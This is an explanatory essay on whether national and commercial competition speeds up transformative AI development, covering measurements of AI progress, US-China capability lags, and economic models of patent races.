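# How national competition affects the pace of transformative AI development

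## What the race is, who is in it, and how pace is measured

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody has built it yet, but a few companies, most of them American, are trying to, and the governments of the United States and China both treat progress in AI as a source of national power. People commonly call this competition a race. Economists, officials and the companies disagree about whether the race brings transformative AI sooner and whether it makes the arrival more dangerous.

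### The terms

Holden Karnofsky of the foundation Open Philanthropy proposed the definition of transformative AI in 2016. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, explains that forecasters often make the term measurable by asking when economic growth would become ten times faster. It distinguishes transformative AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the economy, which may come years after AGI. American factories, for example, adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. Software spreads much faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), so the review warns against assuming that the delay will be as long as in the past.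 Writers on taxation use "transformative AI" more concretely, to mean machines able to do virtually all economically valuable work.

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The American labs usually named are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now also called SpaceXAI). Their main input is compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run models. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) divides a lab's compute among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. All three use the same chips, so a lab that puts a larger share into capability has a smaller share left for customers or safety.

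A race is a competition in which part of each competitor's reward, the prize, depends on arriving before the others. Two competing steelmakers are not racing, because neither gains much by reaching a given output a month before the other. *AI Race*, an essay Prasad and Welch wrote soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, distinguishes definite from indefinite races. A definite race, such as a marathon, has a finish line and a permanent result, and the runners' positions along the way do not matter. An indefinite race has no finish line, a loser can recover, and the aim is never to fall behind. The essay's example is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914. Britain unveiled HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906 and Germany built dreadnoughts of its own, but no single ship settled the rivalry because either side could always build more.

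Prasad and Welch class AI as an indefinite race and conclude that the United States must stay ahead at every moment. Law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) agree in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that there is no finish line, but conclude that a temporary lead brings only minimal rewards. They disagree with Prasad and Welch about how long a lead lasts and how much it is worth while it lasts.

### Two contests under one name

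Frontier labs compete with each other for customers and investors, mostly inside the United States. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, Todd (2026) calculated that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues recount that xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI released major models within 25 days in late 2025, and that each briefly topped the benchmark tables. The following February, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within minutes of each other.

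Labs also guard what they know. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examine its research from the inside, and then removed most of the key evidence from the public report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

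The United States and China compete for economic and military power. The White House titled its AI Action Plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race" and made global dominance the goal. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, though it licenses some, such as Nvidia's H200, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's published aims look different. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The Chinese government wants AI in the country's factories and services to raise growth and cope with an aging population. Its five-year plan of March 2026 commits it only to "explore development paths" for general AI. If these published aims are the whole of Chinese policy, the two governments may be competing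 for different things.

Competition between AI firms differs from competition between the United States and China in who loses and who could restrain it. When Anthropic overtakes OpenAI, OpenAI's shareholders lose but the United States does not. Congress could limit the pace of development at every American lab, but no legislature can do so for labs in both countries. American firms can therefore argue against domestic limits on the grounds that Chinese labs would ignore them.

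### What "faster" can mean

The claim that rivalry makes AI "faster" may mean that transformative AI arrives earlier. It may also mean that rivalry shortens the takeoff period, the time from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Or it may mean that models gain more capability per year.

A burst of investment might make the takeoff period start five years earlier without changing how long it lasts. In Gan's scenario, whose numbers he describes as illustrative rather than as estimates, a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months, but capability reaches the halfway point only after about 15. Someone who measured the yearly rate of progress early in that period and assumed it would stay constant would expect the takeoff to end much later than it does.

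Only the yearly rate can be measured today. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, a LessWrong post by ryan_greenblatt (2025), puts the doubling time of this horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts it at about four months.

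*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure and added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving on tasks that a computer can check, but they were weaker on work that it can't. They designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI development needs a good deal of this uncheckable work, including choosing a research direction.

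Benchmark indexes are the other common measure. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many standard tests into one scale, and Anthropic keeps its own version. METR used Anthropic's index, including scores for unreleased models, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main result, which is that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged the rate to be "around twice" the earlier one, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

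Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any other period look faster by comparison. The figure also covers only one company, and because of the redactions, outsiders must largely rely on METR for the rest.

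In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks from its own staff's research rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. The rate varied widely by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmark charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. His case about the level of ability is strong, but a success rate that doubles in seven months is not slow progress, even if OpenAI is reporting on itself.

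How fast AI seems to progress depends heavily on how it is measured. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that labs compare their models' perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text after the first phase of its training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi explains that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later phases of training, which perplexity does not measure.

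### Why the cause is hard to find

Even a good measure of pace would not show what drives it, because we cannot observe a world in which a single developer builds AI without rivals. In its work at Anthropic, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though this estimate was very uncertain. A developer without competitors would have had the same help from the same models, but nobody can observe whether it would have built them as early or spent as much on using them.

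The evidence is therefore less direct. It comes from theoretical models, experiments and history. A model's results depend on its author's assumptions. Gan, for instance, set the strength of the labs' response to the prize so that three racing labs would devote half their compute to capability research. He thus assumes fast racing and uses the model to explain which forces could sustain it. In experiments, players compete in small games that reward finishing first, with stakes far smaller than a national economy. Historical analogies include the race to build dreadnoughts and the race to land on the Moon, but Sarma and colleagues consider analogies of limited value for a technology without precedent.

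That leaves the behavior of labs and governments, which is real but hard to interpret. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson take this as a sign that a leader's speed makes its competitors move faster. They may be right, but DeepSeek might also have developed a reasoning model on its own.

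### The main positions

Gan and several earlier theorists hold that rivalry speeds up AI development and makes it riskier. Gan models the risk as a hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. A lab that speeds up improves its own odds of winning the prize, but a catastrophe would destroy every lab's stake. The lab therefore ignores the part of the added danger that falls on others, which Gan calls the hazard externality. He also cites Armstrong and colleagues, who showed in 2016 how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. Arbel and Tokson extend the worry to states, each of which may see the other's investment as a threat and invest more in response. The argument also assumes that extra time makes AI safer. Gan's equations allow for the case where delay only adds months spent with dangerous systems, in which going slowly would not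 help.

Others accept that rivalry speeds up AI development and welcome it, provided the right country wins. Prasad and Welch argue that if China had transformative AI first, its economy could pull away from the American one at a compounding rate, and that large wars have gone to the side with more industry. They add that even brief parity might tempt Beijing to move against Taiwan before the chance passed. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, argues more bluntly that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means making AI pursue the goals people intend. Unlike Hegseth, Prasad and Welch allow that they would reconsider if fears for human survival became overwhelming. Their case assumes that moving faster keeps the other side behind, which the o1 episode gives some reason to doubt.

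A third camp regards the race between the United States and China as largely a political story. Transformer traces how American companies have used it, from Mark Zuckerberg's Senate testimony in 2018 to the campaign against a California bill on safety testing in 2024. Transformer also recounts that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money; one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Spending is also lopsided, since the Chinese lab Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Liang's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), published in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, also rejects the metaphor, though the Chinese state is the target of the chip controls and has its own reasons to do so. This camp's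 arguments apply much less to the contest between firms, which would continue without a Chinese rival. If governments believe the story, it can still speed up development, as Transformer and Arbel and Tokson both acknowledge when they call it self-fulfilling.

Some theorists think rivalry can produce restraint. Gan summarizes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance toward a rising safety threshold, and a disaster would strike both. In the model, perpetual racing can be sustained when risk is low but not when it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain pacing, which means developing more slowly than one could so that safety work can catch up. Events in 2026 fit this only in part. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang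 and President Trump did not, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The same month, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, though Trump was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

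### Why distribution belongs to the question

A firm races partly for the profit it can keep after tax, and a government hopes the income will land inside its borders, where it can tax it. In Gan's model, labs slow down when they no longer compete for the prize, so in theory a tax that took most of the winner's extra gain should slow them too. But a government that believes it is racing other governments has a reason not to impose that tax, because the tax would slow the lab it is counting on to win.

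## What the first to arrive would gain

The prize for arriving first includes only what the winner gains beyond what it would have had anyway. If transformative AI leads to a cure for a disease, the second country to build the AI gets the cure too, a little later, so most of that benefit is not part of the prize. A company's prize is the extra profit from having the best model, and a government's is extra economic and military power over its rivals. Both will spend and risk more to arrive first if they believe the prize is larger.

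### How a short lead could grow

The argument for a large prize begins with AI research. If a lab builds AI that can do the work of its own engineers, it can run many copies at once, so its research would speed up and produce better AI, which would speed up the research again. Theorists call this loop an intelligence explosion. A rival six months behind would not yet have entered the loop, so the capability gap would grow even if the delay stayed at six months. The leading country would then use its AI to automate work in the rest of its economy, grow faster than its rival, and turn its wealth and technology into weapons.

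*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this reasoning in order to criticize it. According to the reasoning, the leader could eventually gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, as saying that in this race "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

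Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, describe such a contest as having "momentum", meaning that each step ahead is worth more than the last. In their illustration, AI that is 5 percent better than a rival's might bring its owner an extra 5 percent of world output, and AI that is 10 percent better an extra 20 percent. Advocates of racing tend to overlook their conclusion that, if gains build up in this way, the first steps away from a tie are worth the least and an equal rival can cancel them by investing as much. Two countries that are level and afraid of losing would therefore do better to call off the race, provided each can trust the other to do so.

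On Prasad and Welch's view, a larger economy would be a large part of the gain from arriving first, even without an intelligence explosion. They point out that Germany and Japan began the Second World War with better-run armies, but the Allies could replace their losses and American car makers helped to build tanks and planes.

### What six months or five years would be worth

Prasad and Welch fear that a lead in AI would make the gap between two economies grow exponentially. Whether it would depends on how long the laggard stays behind. As an illustration, suppose two countries have equal output and both grow at 3 percent a year. One gets transformative AI and begins to grow at 10 percent, and the other follows either six months or five years later. During each year of its lead, the leader's output rises relative to the laggard's by a factor of 1.10/1.03, or about 1.068, so after *T* years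 the ratio between the two economies is (1.10/1.03)^*T*.

| Leader's output above the laggard's | Six-month lead | Five-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| When the lead ends | 3.3% | 39% |
| Ten years later, if the laggard also grows at 10% | 3.3% | 39% |
| Ten years later, if the laggard stays at 3% | 99% | 168% |

The leader's percentage advantage compounds only while the laggard grows more slowly, so it stops growing once both countries grow at 10 percent. The gap in dollars then keeps widening at 10 percent a year. A country that got the technology six months late would reach each level of output about four months after the leader, and a country five years late would reach it about three years and five months after. If the laggard grew a little faster than the leader for a time, for instance by copying what had already worked, it could close the gap. At 12 percent growth against 10, it would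 erase the 3.3 percent advantage from a six-month lead in less than two years.

A country cannot dominate a rival just by having an economy 3 percent larger. A 39 percent advantage is more serious, but at these rates it takes a five-year lead. With much faster growth, a short lead would be enough. If AI doubled the leader's output every year, a six-month lead would produce the same 39 percent gap.

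Anyone who expects a lead of months to bring a huge gain must therefore expect either that growth will be far above 10 percent or that the leader will use its lead to stop the other side from catching up. Arbel and Tokson argue that to stop a rival, the leader would have to conquer it, destroy its ability to do AI research and monitor it continually, or threaten it with annihilation. They suspect that politicians who talk of winning have not thought this far ahead.

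### Why a lead may not last

Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a blog post written before GPT-5, compares AI with electricity, cars and computers. Edison, Ford and Gates grew rich, but every developed country now has all three technologies, and these technologies did little to change the balance of power. Britons and Americans pioneered the computer, yet chip manufacturing is now centered in Taiwan.

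The post argues that AI will probably be more like the stealth bomber than like nuclear weapons, which a country either has or does not have. When the United States built a stealth bomber, its rivals had planes that were slightly worse and slightly less stealthy, and a country two years behind in AI would likewise have slightly worse AI. The exception would be AI that improved itself so fast that a lead of a few months became a lead of centuries. The author doubted this would happen because compute was often the limiting resource. AI already contributes to its own development, and METR credited it with most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, but a doubling of pace is still far from enough to turn a lead of months into one of centuries.

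The comparison also leaves out the industrial revolution, the event people use to define transformative AI. Britain industrialized before its rivals and was the strongest power at sea for most of the nineteenth century. But its head start lasted decades, and AI knowledge spreads much faster than steam engines did.

Arbel and Tokson list the ways AI advances spread between developers. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Llama, which Meta had released openly. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a better one, a method called distillation. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.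 Spies could also steal a model outright. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies are at level two or three and only level five would stop a determined effort by a powerful state.

Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft, and in the lithography machines that make the most advanced chips, have lasted for decades because these technologies require factories, capital and skills that people learn only by doing the work. AI depends on those chips, so an advantage in compute should last longer than an advantage in ideas.

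Companies can also lose their customers. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that Polsia, a San Francisco startup, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a MiniMax model. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem. Many customers do pay for the best models. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Some of that difference arises because the Chinese companies tend to give their best models away, so it doesn't cleanly measure the value of a technical lead. But it suggests that a small lead can be very profitable while it lasts.

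### How far behind the followers are

Researchers measure two gaps that people often confuse. One is between American and Chinese models. The other is between closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The gaps overlap because Chinese labs make most of the best open-weight models, but some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. For both gaps, a six-month lag normally means the follower's best model performs about as well as the leader's best did six months earlier.

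Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it had estimated the gap at three months, or about 7 points. The change between the two estimates is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released within days of each other in April 2026, scored 151.6 and 159.4, and their confidence intervals overlapped.

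On narrower tests the lag is usually longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber tasks in October 2026, and about seven months for a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, and the seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. AISI also warned that the result could not show whether open models would match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models had made in April.

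Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, did not match it at first. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint testing by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so 20 times on average. Kimi K3 did better than the previous best open-weight model on both tests.

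Direct comparisons of the two countries give lags of more than half a year. CAISI judged in spring 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier across a suite of benchmarks. 80,000 Hours gives a lag of six and a half months for China's best models across dozens of tests. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag could reach nine months.

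Other reports describe the gap as almost closed. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models performed 6 percent worse than US models in June, compared with 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at about 3 percent in October, though the Chinese state owns the newspaper. These figures compare test scores and don't measure how many months one side is ahead. When the best models approach the top of a test, their scores bunch together even if one side reached that level many months earlier. El Financiero, which also sees the gap closing fast, describes a test in which seven models built a website for a coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly, so the test revealed little about which model was most capable. The prices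 differed more, with Kimi K3 doing the job for $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 for $48.99.

The estimates in months put China three to nine months behind the United States. At 10 percent growth, a lead of this size would produce the gap of a few percent in the worked example. But the estimates mostly cover released models, and an intelligence explosion would begin with models that a lab had not yet released. The gap in capability also depends on the pace of progress. If the frontier moves twice as fast, a rival six months behind is twice as far behind in capability.

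The lag is also shorter than the difference in resources would suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that ten times as much compute gives a lead of one to two years. 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage at about 16 times. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that such an advantage would give a lead of about 13 months if Chinese labs did not distill American models, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half. This account is second-hand, but it fits Arbel and Tokson's claim that leaders speed up their followers.

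### Whether any lead would be decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that arriving first would bring a decisive strategic advantage, even if AGI came soon. If AI improves gradually, the leader might need to be 15 levels ahead on some scale of capability, not just one level past a threshold that gives its owner dominance over everyone with weaker AI, as advocates of racing seem to imagine. They also cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe suggesting that military strength depends mainly on having many weapons, such as drones, which better software cannot quickly manufacture. The leader would also have to overcome its rival's nuclear weapons, and Arbel and Tokson note that many of China's are not connected to any network an AI could attack. A country that feared domination could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers.

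The main reply is that an intelligence explosion could put the leader those 15 levels ahead before anyone reacted. Researchers disagree about whether one is likely. Each extra unit of compute and data tends to improve AI less than the last, which favors followers, but AI that discovers better algorithms might more than offset this. The philosopher David Thorstad published a skeptical analysis in 2024, and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson answered it the following year. Labs might also use AI to make their own systems much harder to steal from. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that none of their arguments is conclusive.

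They answer that even after an intelligence explosion, a country would hold a decisive advantage only if it still controlled its AI, and that such rapid progress makes losing control more likely. This risk lowers the chance of gaining the advantage but not its size, so the argument would not persuade a government confident that it could keep control.

They also model the argument as a simple game. Each country gets 3 points if neither races, and a country that races alone gets 4 while the other gets nothing. Because they doubt the decisive advantage, they cut the 4 to 3, and because a race is dangerous, they give each side only 1 if both race. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does. But with these payoffs a country still never does worse by racing, since it gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and 1 instead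 of nothing if its rival races. The case for restraint therefore has to rest on either their further claim that a country which holds back makes its rival less likely to race, or the possibility, which they mention but leave out of the payoffs, that a catastrophe caused by the race would be worse than losing it.

### Acting on the belief

Nobody can check how much the first to develop transformative AI would gain until someone has done it, so governments and investors act on what they expect. In January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day when investors concluded from DeepSeek's R1 that China had caught up, but Chinese models were still behind the best American ones almost two years later.

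David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". That follows only if a lead of a few months is very valuable. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China the United States would need before it could safely slow down. None had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead was always better. Qian attributes this more to anxiety than to benchmarks. If no lead is ever large enough, a more accurate measurement will not persuade a government that it can safely slow down.

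The belief could also start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a state which expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to attack first. It would have that reason even if AI could never provide such an advantage.

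## Why competitors invest more than a single developer would

Economists have modeled races to invent since the 1970s, usually patent races, because a patent gives the whole reward to whoever finishes first. In most of these models, competition brings the invention sooner. This is partly because two research programs are more likely than one to succeed in a given year, which has little to do with rivalry. The rest of the speedup comes from each firm trying to win a prize that would otherwise go to someone else.

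### Buying a chance of success

Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) models firms competing to make the same invention. Each firm's research spending determines its success rate, the chance per year that it makes the invention if it hasn't yet done so. Spending more raises the rate, but beyond some point each extra dollar adds less. The first firm to succeed receives the entire reward.

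In Loury's model, where firms pay the full cost at the start, each firm spends less as more rivals join because it is less likely to win. The first success still comes sooner because more firms are trying. Each firm also spends more than would be best for all the firms together, because some of its chance of winning comes from reducing the others' chances.

Lee and Wilde (1980) changed Loury's assumption about costs. In their model, firms pay mainly as they go and stop paying once any firm succeeds. Each firm then spends more as rivalry grows, which reverses one of Loury's results. Frontier labs have both ongoing and upfront costs. They pay for salaries and rented computing month by month, but a data center costs billions before it can be used to train anything.

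### One developer, two partners or two rivals

An example with invented numbers shows how much of the speed-up comes from rivalry. Suppose the prize is 100, the discount rate is 5 percent a year, and a program with success rate *h* costs 500*h*² a year, so that doubling the rate costs four times as much. As in Lee and Wilde's model, developers pay as they go, but here they have no start-up cost. If a rival's success rate is *a*, a developer's expected profit is

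*W* = (100*h* − 500*h*²) / (*h* + *a* + 0.05)

The top line is the expected gain per year minus the cost. Dividing by the bottom line turns this into a present value, which is smaller if the race will probably end soon. The developer chooses the *h* that makes *W* as large as possible, which gives

1000*h* = 100 − *W*

The left side is the cost of raising the success rate slightly. The right side is the net gain from success. The winner gets 100 but gives up the chance of winning later, which was worth *W*.

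A single developer has no rival, so *a* is zero and the condition becomes *h*² + 0.1*h* − 0.01 = 0. The solution is a success rate of 6.2 percent, which gives an average wait of 1/*h*, or 16.2 years. Two partners who maximize their joint profit solve *h*² + 0.05*h* − 0.005 = 0, and each chooses 5 percent. Two rivals solve 300*h*² − 10*h* − 1 = 0, and each chooses 7.7 percent.

| | Success rate of each program | Total spending per year | Total expected profit | Average wait |
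|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 6.2% | 1.9 | 38.2 | 16.2 years |
| Two partners | 5.0% | 2.5 | 50.0 | 10 years |
| Two rivals | 7.7% | 5.9 | 46.5 | 6.5 years |

In the example, adding a second program as a partner shortens development by 6.2 years, and making the two programs rivals shortens it by another 3.5. The rivals spend more than twice as much per year as the partners and earn less in total. When one rival wins, the other loses a position worth 23.2, and neither considers the loss its win would cause the other when deciding how fast to go. The example leaves out any public benefit from getting the invention earlier and any danger from faster development.

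The larger saving, which comes from the second program, doesn't strictly require competition. In the example, costs rise steeply within each program, so two moderate efforts cost less than one big one, and a single company could get the same benefit by running two separate teams. Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, present a model in which the number of projects and the effort spent on them don't depend on the number of firms.

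Doubling the prize from 100 to 200 would shorten the average wait to 10 years for the single developer and 3.4 years for the two rivals. The results also change if developers pay their costs up front, as in Loury's model. With costs set so that the single developer again takes 16.2 years on average, each rival would choose a success rate of 5.9 percent, slightly lower than the single developer's, but the average wait with two rivals would still fall to 8.4 years.

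The single developer in the table has no older product to protect. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, describes Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that a monopolist gains less from a new technology because it replaces profits the monopolist already earns. If the single developer earned 1 a year from a product the invention would make obsolete, its average wait would rise from 16.2 years to 19.1. Likewise, a company with a profitable search engine gains less than a newcomer would from an AI that answers the same questions.

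### When the laggard gives up

In such models, a firm that has failed for ten years is no closer to success than one that starts today. Doraszelski (2003) calls these models memoryless because what a firm learned from past research doesn't affect its current spending. No firm can pull ahead, so the models cannot show what happens when one does.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models races in which knowledge accumulates. In one of its models, a firm must complete a fixed number of steps. In each period it can do nothing, take one step, or take two steps for more than twice the cost of one. It sees what its rival did only after the period ends.

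Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the prize is 100 and the invention takes four steps. Taking one step in a period costs 5, and taking two costs 15. A firm on its own takes one step per period, so it finishes after four periods and spends 20. Two firms that start level each take two steps per period, so both finish after two periods and spend 30 each, with an equal chance of winning the prize. The race halves the time and triples total spending, and each firm's expected profit is 20, compared with 80 for the firm on its own.

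If one firm is two steps ahead, the other gives up at once, because even a double step would leave it behind once the leader moved too. The leader then slows to the pace of a firm with no competition. If the gap is one step, the follower may either quit or take a double step to catch up, and the leader may take a double step to prevent this. In the example, when the leader is three steps from the end, the follower quits immediately with a probability of 89 percent.

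A larger prize makes tied rivals race at full speed for longer and makes a leader work harder against a rival one step behind, but it does not bring back a rival two steps behind. Followers stay in the race because they might leapfrog the leader, that is, overtake it in knowledge. They can do this if the leader notices their progress too late. As this delay shrinks, so does the lead needed to end the contest, until any lead is enough. A lucky breakthrough can also put a follower ahead, as Fudenberg and colleagues show in another model, where firms must make a preliminary discovery before they can work on the final invention.

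Other models agree that rivalry matters most when the rivals are close. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it were alone, and that competition affects it only in the first stage of the race, if at all. The follower mattered more when they added technological uncertainty in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). The leader worked harder than the follower, and effort rose as the gap narrowed. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found much the same for a race with two stages.

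People seem to behave similarly. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports a laboratory game that paired anonymous volunteers and varied who started ahead and how far away the target was. Average effort was highest when the two players were level. The stakes were small, so the result supports the direction of the theory but cannot show how strongly companies would respond.

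### What other industries show

In the best-known empirical study of competition and innovation, published in 2005, Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues examined British listed companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were, and innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. Innovation was highest at intermediate levels of competition, so the graph looked like an upside-down U.

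The explanation is close to that of the race models. Tougher competition gives evenly matched firms more reason to get ahead and escape it, but it reduces the profit that a firm far behind could earn by catching up, so that firm tries less. As competition increases, more industries end up with a clear leader and a discouraged follower, and innovation falls.

Later studies did not always find the same curve. In 2013, Aamir Hashmi applied the method to American manufacturers and found that innovation fell slightly as competition rose. Juan Correa argued in 2012 that the British result had combined two different periods. He found that more competition went with more innovation before the early 1980s, but he found no clear relation afterwards.

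Gilbert's survey helps explain why the results vary. In theory, the effect of competition depends on whether an innovator can exclude imitators and on whether the innovation is a new product or a cheaper way to make an old one, but most studies do not separate these cases. For new products, Gilbert found little evidence that monopoly helps and some evidence that competition does. The inverted U is therefore a reason to doubt that more competition always means faster progress, but we can't use it to determine where the AI industry lies on the curve. Patents would also be a poor measure of progress at labs that keep their best methods secret.

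### How well the theory fits AI

Frontier labs are closely matched and expect a very large prize, two of the conditions under which rivals push each other hardest. Their knowledge also accumulates, as in the models of Fudenberg and colleagues, since each generation of AI systems helps to build the next.

Anyone can test a released model within hours, but outsiders rarely know what a lab has built and not yet released. In the 1983 model, this kind of delay in seeing rivals' progress helps keep followers in the race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes it in a model of pacing, where rivals see a firm's new capabilities only when the firm deploys them. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds.

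Chinese labs continue to compete in AI despite having far less compute than American labs. They may believe they can still overtake the leaders, or second place may pay well enough. Some startups are switching to cheaper models, which suggests that second place pays something. Fudenberg and Koh's economic model has no single winner. Each firm earns profits continuously, and these rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

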